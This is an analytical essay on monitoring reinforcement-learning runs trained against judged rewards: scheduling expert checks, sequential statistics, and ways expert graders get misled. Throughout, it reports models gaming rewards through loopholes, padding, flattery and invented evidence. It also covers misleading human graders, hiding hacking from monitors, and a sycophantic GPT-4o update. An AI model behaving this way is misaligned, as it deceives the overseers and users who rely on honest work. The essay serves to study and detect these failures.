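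*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a model can safely move from its starting point, measured by KL. In their theory, the safe KL grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Using 500 times as much data, the range they tested, would add only about 6 to it. In their experiments, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one. The result is also hard to apply to a judge that reads a rubric, because there is no obvious number of comparisons to put into the formula.

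The evidence for agents is more limited. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that agents improving themselves against a judge learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task, because points are easiest to gain where the two differ. The paper also describes attempts to correct a judge of code quality using 54 repositories labeled by experts, but four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no progress. Revising a rubric during training is therefore not enough reason to check less often.

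Programming tasks with known loopholes provide better evidence on timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. Onset varied even between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the error averaged 23.5%. A schedule copied from one earlier run could easily be off by more.

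Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a small model, predicted the median onset of hacking in a larger model with an error of 11.3%. This could help a developer decide when to start checking more often. But the simulator needs a program that can recognize hacking, and with a judged reward, developers may not know what the hacking looks like until an expert finds it.

### Where to put the checks

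Given this uncertainty, a reasonable starting point is to space expert rounds at equal intervals of distance. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. With constant settings, spacing rounds by steps would then give nearly the same schedule as spacing them by distance. The choice matters when the learning rate changes, a penalty holds the model near its starting point, or a developer reuses a schedule in a run with other settings.

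The curve also indicates how far apart the rounds can be. A checkpoint at $x$ times the peak distance keeps a share $x(1 - \log x)$ of the peak gain, for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose experts grade checkpoints at distances of 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. If the peak lies anywhere in that range, the best of the four keeps at least 94% of the peak gain. This assumes that the curve holds and that the experts can identify the best checkpoint. The second assumption will usually be harder to meet.

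KL distance is also an imperfect measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of several answers, so distances aren't comparable between methods. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behavior a great deal without adding much KL. And because KL adds up over the words in an answer, it can grow just because the answers get longer.

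The developer should add grading rounds while the proxy score is rising fast, since whatever the model is learning quickly may be a shortcut. One possible rule is to grade whenever $d$ has grown by 2.5 or the proxy score has gained another half a standard deviation, whichever comes first. The developer should not skip rounds when the proxy score is flat. In Yang and colleagues' largest science run, the training reward averaged 94.8% over steps 400 to 600, which left little room for it to rise, but the gold score had fallen far below its peak.

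### The price of looking repeatedly

Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and a developer runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Repeated tests that share data raise fewer false alarms than independent tests. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a clinical trial scenario in which researchers test the accumulating results ten times. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to nearly 20%, and a significance threshold of 1.07% for each test brings it back to 5%. Expert rounds that reuse some tasks or grades will probably have a false-alarm rate between those of independent tests and repeated tests of accumulating results.

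The simplest remedy is an error budget. A developer planning ten rounds can test each at the 0.5% level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however the results are related. Detecting the same change then takes about 70% more comparisons per round. The developer can instead act only on two significant results in a row. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, that happens by chance about 2% of the time, but the developer has to wait for the second result. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) develops this idea for tests with no planned end and shows that the standard can't stay constant in that case.

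A confidence sequence lets a developer check the results any number of times. It is a series of intervals, one after each new result, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) describes related tests, which measure evidence with a number that has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 if nothing is wrong, no matter when the developer stops.

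One way to build such a number is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fifth of the current total on the old version in every comparison. The total grows by 20% when the old version wins and shrinks by 20% when the new one does. If the new version is at least as good, the bets don't favor the gambler, so reaching $20 is unlikely. If the old version wins 60 of the first 100 comparisons, the total is about $7.50. If it wins 90 of the first 150, the total is $20.50 and the developer can conclude that the new version is worse.

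This requires each bet to be fair given the earlier results, which fails if one harsh grader supplies many verdicts in a row. It also works badly when a decline follows an improvement. If the new version wins 60% of the first 200 comparisons, the gambler is left with a tiny fraction of a cent and would need to win hundreds more bets to recover. *CELEUS* (2026) and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) apply such methods to a model's score on a fixed set of questions. The model doesn't change there, so this problem doesn't arise.

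### A cumulative-sum test, step by step

A cumulative-sum test forgets good results, so it suits a run that may improve before it declines. Suppose a judge from another developer compares each checkpoint's work with that of an earlier reference checkpoint on 100 tasks. If the two are equally good, the win rate should be about 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. Let $y_i$ be the number of standard errors by which check $i$ is above 50%. The running total of bad results, in the form given by *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, is:

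$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} - y_i - k)$$

The constant $k$ is an allowance for ordinary bad luck. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, setting it to half the drop one wants to detect gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. To detect a fall to a 40% win rate, which is two standard errors, $k$ should be 1. With an alarm threshold of 2, five checks might look like this:

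| Check | Win rate against the reference | $y$ | Running total $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 41% | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 42% | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 41% | −1.8 | 2.2 (alarm) |

None of the five results is significant by itself at the 5% level, but together the last three raise an alarm. By a standard approximation, these settings give a false alarm about once in 280 checks and detect a fall to 40% after 2.7 checks on average.

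Both models should make new attempts for every check. If the reference's first attempts were unusually good, reusing them would make every later checkpoint look worse, and the same luck would count as new evidence in the running total each time. The developer also needs to replace the reference with a newer checkpoint when the model clearly improves. Otherwise, the model could lose much of its gain and still beat the old reference.

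### Cheap signals and expert rounds

Inexpensive signals can be measured at every checkpoint, and experts can be brought in when one of them indicates a problem. The proxy score, the distance and the average answer length take almost no compute to record, and measuring the self-internalization gap requires only the model itself. A judge from another developer costs more. Yang and colleagues' gold judge was 20 times as expensive as their training judge, but it graded far fewer answers. If every training step involves 2,000 graded attempts, having a judge that expensive grade 200 answers every 20 steps adds about 10% to the cost of judging.

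Frequent signals are useful because shortcuts can spread quickly. In most of the hacked runs by Wang and colleagues, a shortcut could go from rare to common between two expert rounds 250 steps apart. Monitoring answer length alone isn't enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes padding, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways to gain reward, so a model may use several.

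This plan can fail because a signal with the same blind spots as the training judge will miss the same problems. The self-internalization gap, for instance, did not detect the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical run. A second judge without the rubric would have detected it, but could miss a legal error that most language models make. Some expert rounds therefore have to be scheduled in advance and carried out however good the automated signals look.

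The signals also need to stay out of the reward. Deng and colleagues note that adding a hacking monitor to the reward can teach a model to hide its hacking. Something similar could happen more slowly if a developer restarts training after every alarm and keeps whichever run sets off no alarm.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps over 20 days, and $d$ grows evenly to 10. The second judge checks the model every 20 steps. Experts grade at steps 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, and the developer keeps a fifth round in reserve for an alarm. In each round, the experts compare the current model with the best earlier version 200 times. Testing each round for a decline at the 1% level keeps the chance of a false alarm over all five rounds to at most 5%.

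Now suppose that at some point the work suddenly gets worse, so that the model would win only 40% of these comparisons. Each round then has about a 70% chance of detecting the decline. If scheduled rounds are $s$ steps apart and each detects the decline with probability $P$, the average delay, ignoring the end of the run, is:

$$\text{delay} = s\left(\frac{1}{P} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = 250\left(\frac{1}{0.7} - \frac{1}{2}\right) \approx 230 \text{ steps}$$

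The cheap signals shorten the delay in detecting a decline. Suppose the second judge can detect 60% of such declines and takes about 45 steps to do so. If the experts then fail to confirm the decline, the developer has to wait for the scheduled rounds. Under these assumptions, the average delay falls to about 160 steps. Without scheduled rounds, the developer would miss 58% of declines: the 40% that the judge can't detect and the 18% that it detects but the experts fail to confirm.

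Five rounds require 1,000 comparisons. At 109 minutes each, these take about 1,800 expert hours, or $86,000 at the wage implied by GDPval. Over 50 checkpoints, the second judge has up to an 18% chance of raising a false alarm. This is acceptable because a false alarm only uses up the reserve round and doesn't stop training.

Splitting the same work into smaller rounds doesn't necessarily help. The table divides the 800 scheduled comparisons in three ways, with the same total error budget and without the second judge:

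| Scheduled rounds | Comparisons per round | Chance that a round detects the decline | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 28% | 390 steps |
| 4 | 200 | 70% | 230 steps |
| 2 | 400 | 98% | 260 steps |

Eight small rounds do worst because the developer tests each one separately and by a stricter standard. Combining their results in a cumulative sum would cut the delay to about 250 steps. A gradual decline like the one in Gao and colleagues' curve would take longer to detect under any of these plans, but it would do less damage at first.

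### Should training wait for the experts?

These delays don't include grading time. One round of 200 comparisons takes about 363 hours to grade. If 20 experts each grade for six hours a day, they finish in three days, or 150 training steps, and the average total delay rises from 160 to 310 steps. Sixty experts would finish in one day, at little extra cost apart from recruitment. For a run like this, hiring more graders would shorten the delay more than adding another round.

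Whether to pause training depends on what else the computers could do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a round will show a decline. If training continues for the three days, the developer will waste 0.6 days of computing on average. If training pauses and the machines stand idle, the developer loses all three days. If another job could use the machines at 70% of their value, pausing loses only 0.9 days, and it becomes the better choice once the chance of a decline is above 30%. An alarm from the second judge could easily raise the chance that far.

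In most cases, training should continue while the experts grade, as long as the developer saves enough checkpoints to go back. The developer should wait for the grades before releasing the model, starting another stage of training from it, or using its output to train other models, because acting on the grades would be much harder afterward.

A short run may finish before the experts return their first grades, as Mahmoud and colleagues' day-and-a-half runs would have. The developer can then have experts grade saved checkpoints, starting with the last one and one from the middle. If the middle one is better, they can grade the checkpoints near it next. This takes fewer expert hours than grading every checkpoint, but it could pick the wrong one if quality falls and recovers more than once.

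## When expert graders are misled

Waiting for expert grades helps only if those grades are accurate. Experts have limited time, and they can overlook a mistake or be swayed by a confident tone. If training makes these errors more common, the experts' scores can rise along with the training judge's even though the work is no better.

### An early experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers, so they could check the graders' judgments as well as the model's answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (some 3,800 words) and argued for its choice. The graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task,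 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers trained small models on rewards meant to imitate human ratings. Graders then accepted far more wrong answers:

| Task | Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model for general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% |
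| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. With the first reward, graders were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence, while the untrained one sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass every test a grader wrote.

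Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of this to bugs. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models saw none of the passage. When they reran the experiment with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. When they supplied full passages and used a model that could read them and reasoned before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward.

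The critics corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found a milder fault that cut short about 30% of problem descriptions. They said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that hiding the passage simulates people who have no time to check long sources.

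The critics are probably right that we can learn little from the reading results about well-built training. But the graders did have the passage, and they still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. They had three minutes, about a fifth of the time it takes to read a text that long. Leaving out the passage is also an easy mistake to repeat with a judged reward. For example, a training judge that reads a lease memo without the lease can only reward how convincing the memo sounds.

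### What later studies add

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar effect with model judges. Training a model on school mathematics problems raised the share of its answers that the judge accepted from about 72% to 94%, but a hidden comparison with the known answers showed no gain in accuracy. Three judges from different model families still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the training judge had accepted.

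That experiment suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The shortened passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task had much the same effect. Misleading answers may therefore be most likely on tasks where the model has little chance of earning the reward honestly. This is a reason to include some tasks the model usually fails when checking a training run, although tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails are better for measuring progress.

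Professional knowledge only partly protects graders from being misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. They were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

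Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), access to a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. The physicians rated whether a source supported the advice, so some may have rated a source as supporting because they already believed the answer.

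These studies show that this kind of material can mislead experts. They don't show how much training on a judged reward would worsen the problem, because none of them measured professionals' mistakes before and after a training run.

### Errors that graders lack time to find

GDPval's graders spent over an hour on average comparing work that takes a professional about seven hours to produce. In that time, a grader can see whether a financial model is complete and well organized, but may not discover that one growth rate came from the wrong year's accounts.

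*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers some evidence from real work. Drafts that clinicians chose to use contained 0.27 errors on average, compared with 0.69 in the comparison group, so their judgment was quite useful. But a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used were subtle errors of reasoning, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care. A language model counted the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

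*For the record*, a review of automatic clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be harder to find than mistakes, because the reader has to recognize what isn't there.

This complicates the finding that GPT-5 lost on GDPval mainly because of bad formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues based that finding on the graders' own explanations, and a grader with an hour or two can spot a broken table much more easily than a bad assumption. They found few accuracy errors, which may mean that GPT-5's calculations were good or that the graders missed some of its mistakes.

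### Layout and length

The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five points told it to check its work for correctness, inspect the pages as images, and avoid unusual characters and excess verbosity. Patwardhan and colleagues report that black squares had appeared in over half of the model's PDFs without this prompt. The prompt eliminated them and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%.

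Most of that gain is probably real, since no client wants a report full of black squares. Some of it may come from better calculations, because the prompt asked for those too. Presentation becomes a problem for the check when graders give it more weight than substance, for example by preferring a well-formatted memo with errors about the lease to a plain, correct one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors.

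Length has a similar effect on rubric scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria and can raise a score without making the answer more useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts its HealthBench Professional scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

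Here $s$ is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters and $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$. On a 100-point scale, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 1.47 points, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2,894 characters, so the penalty lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. OpenAI estimated the penalty by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings.

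The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, a set of harder questions, the penalty is 3.92 points per 500 characters. KMed-31B's answers there averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. The adjusted scores imply that KMed-31B led by about 41.7 to 38.9 before the adjustment, and it trailed by 25.3 to 41.2 afterward. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the size of the penalty, and a rate estimated on OpenAI's models may not suit a model whose extra text is more or less useful.

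Developers can also optimize for the length correction. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, reports that a length target cut the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. If the rubric score stayed the same, that cut would add 4.7 points to the corrected score. Clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, but the score doesn't measure that.

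Expert comparisons have no standard adjustment of this kind. A developer could have the untrained model write each memo at two lengths and ask graders which version they prefer. If the longer memo wins 60% of the time, some of a trained model's gain may come from writing longer memos. Detecting a preference of that size would cost about $17,000, and graders might prefer the longer memos because they are better. Reporting the win rate separately for pairs of similar length is much cheaper, but those pairs may not be typical.

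### Graders who recognize the model

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that, even without model names on the files, graders may have recognized OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its use of the first person. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Recognition may be less common than this suggests. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a study of patient messages in which participants identified 73% of GPT's messages but only 50% of the doctors' own. They often suspected AI even when a doctor had written the message, so overall accuracy was only about 62%.

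GDPval's graders saw the deliverables side by side, which makes it easier to tell which one is the AI's. Under the usual statistical model of such judgments, the participants in the patient-message study would pick out the AI message about 67% of the time if they were shown pairs. Graders who see dozens of pairs could learn to do better.

When both pieces of work come from the same model, before and after training, a dislike of AI affects both. But graders may learn that the longer piece with more headings usually comes from the newer version, and expect it to be better. After each verdict, the developer can ask the grader to take a few seconds to guess which piece came from the newer version. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding worked. Mostly correct guesses are harder to interpret, because graders may just be guessing that the better piece came from the newer version.

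### Graders who ask a chatbot

A grader paid per comparison can save an hour by pasting both memos into a chatbot. The number of graders who do this is unknown. The closest evidence comes from a trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on fictitious cases and about 70% did. They had permission and 20 hours of training in AI, so the figure may not apply to graders who are told not to use chatbots. Doctors whose version of ChatGPT gave deliberately wrong suggestions scored significantly lower.

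Graders are probably most tempted to defer to AI when its output is hardest to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Even a minority of such graders could change the result. Suppose the trained model has not improved, so honest experts prefer its work 50% of the time, while a chatbot with the training judge's tastes prefers it 80% of the time. If a quarter of the graders copy the chatbot's verdicts, the win rate will be 57.5%, which looks like a modest improvement. Paying graders by the hour removes part of the incentive to copy. Having them work on a supervised computer without a chatbot is more reliable, but it costs more and excludes some of the best professionals.

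### Why training makes these mistakes more likely

A judge trained on human data can learn human weaknesses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this happens with flattery. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their preferences scores agreement higher, and a model trained against that reward model agrees more often. A tenant who believes it can end its lease early would then get a memo that supports this belief, and a busy lawyer with the same first impression might accept it. Language models used as training judges have often learned from human preferences too.

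Graders can also miss more errors without becoming any more gullible. Suppose 40 of 100 memos contain a serious error before training and 40 still do afterward. Graders catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of hidden ones. The training judge also notices mainly the obvious ones, so training removes those and leaves the hidden ones:

| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
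|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 | 29 | 11 |
| After training | 10 | 30 | 15 | 25 |

The experts would report that serious errors had fallen by half. Wen and colleagues found something similar in the programming task, where the trained model made fewer of the common errors that people usually look for.

### Planting errors

A developer can measure what graders miss by planting known errors in some deliverables. In a lease memo, someone could change the notice period, cite the wrong clause or delete the paragraph about a guarantor. The same error should go into both the old and new models' memos, with different graders for each. If graders catch 70% of the errors in the old memos and 50% in the new ones, something about the new style makes errors harder to notice. Detecting a difference that large takes about 93 planted errors per model and $16,000 of grading in total, nearly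 as much as a full round of direct comparisons. Grading 50 planted errors in one model's work would cost $4,300 and measure the catch rate to within about 14 points. Professionals also need time to write the errors, and the altered memos can't count toward the win rate.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers this way by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, so a test for human graders should also include errors made by deleting material. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. A developer can measure them by including some memos known to be sound.

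The method also works on automatic tests. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, read the test code for 25 software tasks and found that in 13 of them a deliverable could alter the source data and still pass every test.

Planted errors can be too easy to find. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people rated 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers and found that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences. A trained model's own mistakes, by contrast, may come with a whole argument supporting them.

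A catch rate measured on the wrong mix of errors can also make a false improvement look real. In the example above, suppose half of the planted errors are obvious and half are hidden. Graders would catch 55% of them both before and after training. Dividing the number of errors they reported by that rate gives an estimate of 53 bad memos before training and 27 after, although the true number was 40 both times. The developer therefore needs to examine some of the model's work more closely at each checkpoint to learn what kinds of errors it makes.

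### Slower and more critical grading

Experts can check the ordinary grading by spending much longer on a small random sample. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people could do the task well when they had time. Five hours on each of 40 comparisons would cost about $9,000, more than twice the usual price. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the direction of the changes matters. If 12 change in favor of the old model and three in favor of the new one, the ordinary grading probably overrates the new one. The errors found this way can also make later planted-error tests more realistic.

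Grading accuracy and presentation separately adds only a few minutes per comparison. It shows whether a higher win rate comes from better analysis or better slides, but good presentation can still raise the accuracy grade. In a stricter version, one expert grades the plain text for accuracy and another grades the finished file for presentation. This roughly doubles the grading cost and doesn't suit work such as slide decks, where part of the meaning is in the layout.

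A second grader could instead look for the most serious error in each deliverable and show where it is, leaving the first grader to decide whether it matters. This also roughly doubles the cost. Both deliverables need the same scrutiny, since a determined critic can find fault with almost anything. Additional readers can catch many more errors. In Litvak's test, all the AI reviewers together caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. AI reviewers could cheaply suggest errors for an expert to confirm, but the expert would lose time on false alarms, and the omissions might still go unnoticed.

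Some errors appear only when someone uses the work. Hua and colleagues argue that whether work is complete depends partly on whether the next person can inspect and use it. A developer could test this by having a colleague draft the termination letter from the lease memo, or update the financial model with next quarter's figures. The test might add several hours per task, and would reveal only errors that affect the next step.

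Follow-up can show whether advice held up in a dispute or a forecast came true. For real client work, this can take months, too long to guide most training runs. For some tasks based on past cases, the outcome is already known. A lawyer who wrote a task from an old lease dispute can tell the graders afterward which argument the court rejected, and they can check which memo relied on it. Such tasks cost little extra, but there are few of them, a court's decision doesn't always show which advice was better, and the model may have read about the case in training.

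## What expert checks have found and how to act on them

The most direct way to test a judged reward is to have experts compare a model's work before and after training on that reward. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, and the experts mostly preferred the trained model's plans.

### Research plans before and after training

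The researchers, mainly at Meta, had a model extract research goals from published papers, with ten rubric criteria for each goal. They trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for these goals. A frozen copy of the model from before this training graded the plans. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as justifying each choice and avoiding unnecessary cost. A plan longer than 750 words lost a full point, the most a plan could earn, so the model couldn't gain marks by writing at length.

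Once the model was trained, 25 machine-learning experts compared the two models' plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time (±5.3 points). Three experts judged each pair of plans at 45 minutes per comparison, which comes to 225 hours of work, or about $9,500 at the wage implied by GDPval.

When all three experts agreed, the trained model won on 31 goals and lost on 2. This lopsided split adds little to the 70% figure, because three experts who each independently preferred the trained model 70% of the time would all choose it on about 34 goals and all reject it on about 3. The result looks like a moderate preference across most goals rather than a strong preference on some and none on the rest.

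The experts also compared the plans on particular qualities:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, graded plans throughout training, and its marks had predicted the last of these results. Its marks for cost and effort fell while the training judge's marks on the same guideline rose. The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge after about step 120, when the plans started to include more superfluous detail, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

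This is encouraging for the plan to monitor a run with a second judge and use experts for only a few rounds. However, the experts never saw plans from after step 120, so their verdicts can't confirm that stopping early helped. Model judges were also unreliable on individual plans. A panel of three frontier models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Goel and colleagues also point out that developers of frontier models would need experts during training too, because they have no stronger model to use as a judge.

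Nobody carried out the plans, so a thorough plan that would fail in practice could still have won. Only models graded the plans in medicine and the other sciences, where the trained models' scores rose by a relative 12% to 22%.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports another human comparison after rubric training, this time against a rival called DR Tulu. Three evaluators each compared 30 pairs of research reports, one by the trained model and one by DR Tulu, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on all three qualities they rated, most clearly on factual support, which the training had targeted. This result is useful for choosing between products, but it doesn't show that training helped, because the model might have beaten DR Tulu before training too. With 30 tasks and three verdicts on each, the margin of error is also about ±13 points, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between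 verdicts on the same task.

### Working code that maintainers reject

In software, tests can replace the judge, but a code change can pass them and still be unwanted. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the 47 changes written by people.

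Dividing the agents' acceptance rates by that 68% corrects for good work being rejected because of strict or inconsistent reviewing, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this correction, the agents' test scores were on average 24 points higher than their acceptance scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were only badly written, but others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the problem.

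The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Across five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. A difference that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Among the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and none of the agents could revise its work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would.

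Developers can apply the same correction to gold checks on other kinds of work. For example, if a developer mixes a few dozen memos that clients were happy with into the grading, and lawyers reject a third of them, a low acceptance rate for the model's memos looks less alarming.

An acceptance rate is less useful when nearly everything fails. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR's report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. An acceptance rate of zero can't show this progress because a nearly useful evaluation counts the same as nonsense, but directly comparing the work of old and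 new models could.

### The GPT-4o update

A correct warning from experts is wasted if nobody has decided how to act on it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

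The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new reward came from people rather than a training judge, but it had the same weakness, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for flattery. The company considered holding the update back based on the testers' impressions alone, but released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong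 decision.

The user test was a poor check because it shared a measure with the reward. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, in such tests, so a model that had learned to win approval would also do well there. The testers, who were experienced designers of model behavior, gave more independent opinions. But those opinions were informal, and OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts or how strong the doubts were.

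When testers have doubts about an update, it is more useful to measure the problem they suspect than to stop the release automatically. Testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened. The testers could have compared the old and new versions blind on conversations where a user was wrong or upset, with a rule set beforehand for what result would block the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative signals even when user tests look good.

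### Do graded gains predict use?

We would expect customers to use a model more if experts prefer its new work. OpenAI's economists tested something close to this in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026). They compared how much GPT-5.6 improved on GDPval's tasks with how fast business users in 19 kinds of department, such as research and sales, shifted their requests toward OpenAI's frontier models. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

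A correlation of 0.34 means differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments (0.34 squared). With only 19 departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would appear about 15% of the time. It would take about 34 departments for the same correlation to be significant at the 5% level.

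The true relationship could also be stronger than it looks. GDPval has few tasks per occupation, so the measured gain for each department contains a lot of noise, and noise in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of variation in measured gains that reflects real differences. If reliability were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.34 would imply a true correlation of about 0.48.

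Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that better work caused the growth. OpenAI may put the most effort into tasks that its fastest-growing customers ask for. Usage can also grow by a large percentage in departments that used frontier models very little, for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a new default setting. It's also unclear from the news report whether people or a model graded the GDPval work. If a model did, the figure isn't evidence about experts' grades.

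The link between scores and use can also change quickly. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* estimated that each 10-point rise in a model's intelligence score went with 20% more developer traffic in October 2026, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. A developer therefore shouldn't forecast sales from a higher win rate.

A more informative test would randomly give some of a company's users the new version and measure how much they edit each file before sending it on. The amount of editing measures the work more directly than the number of requests, which can rise because the first answer was bad. The test would still miss errors that users don't notice.

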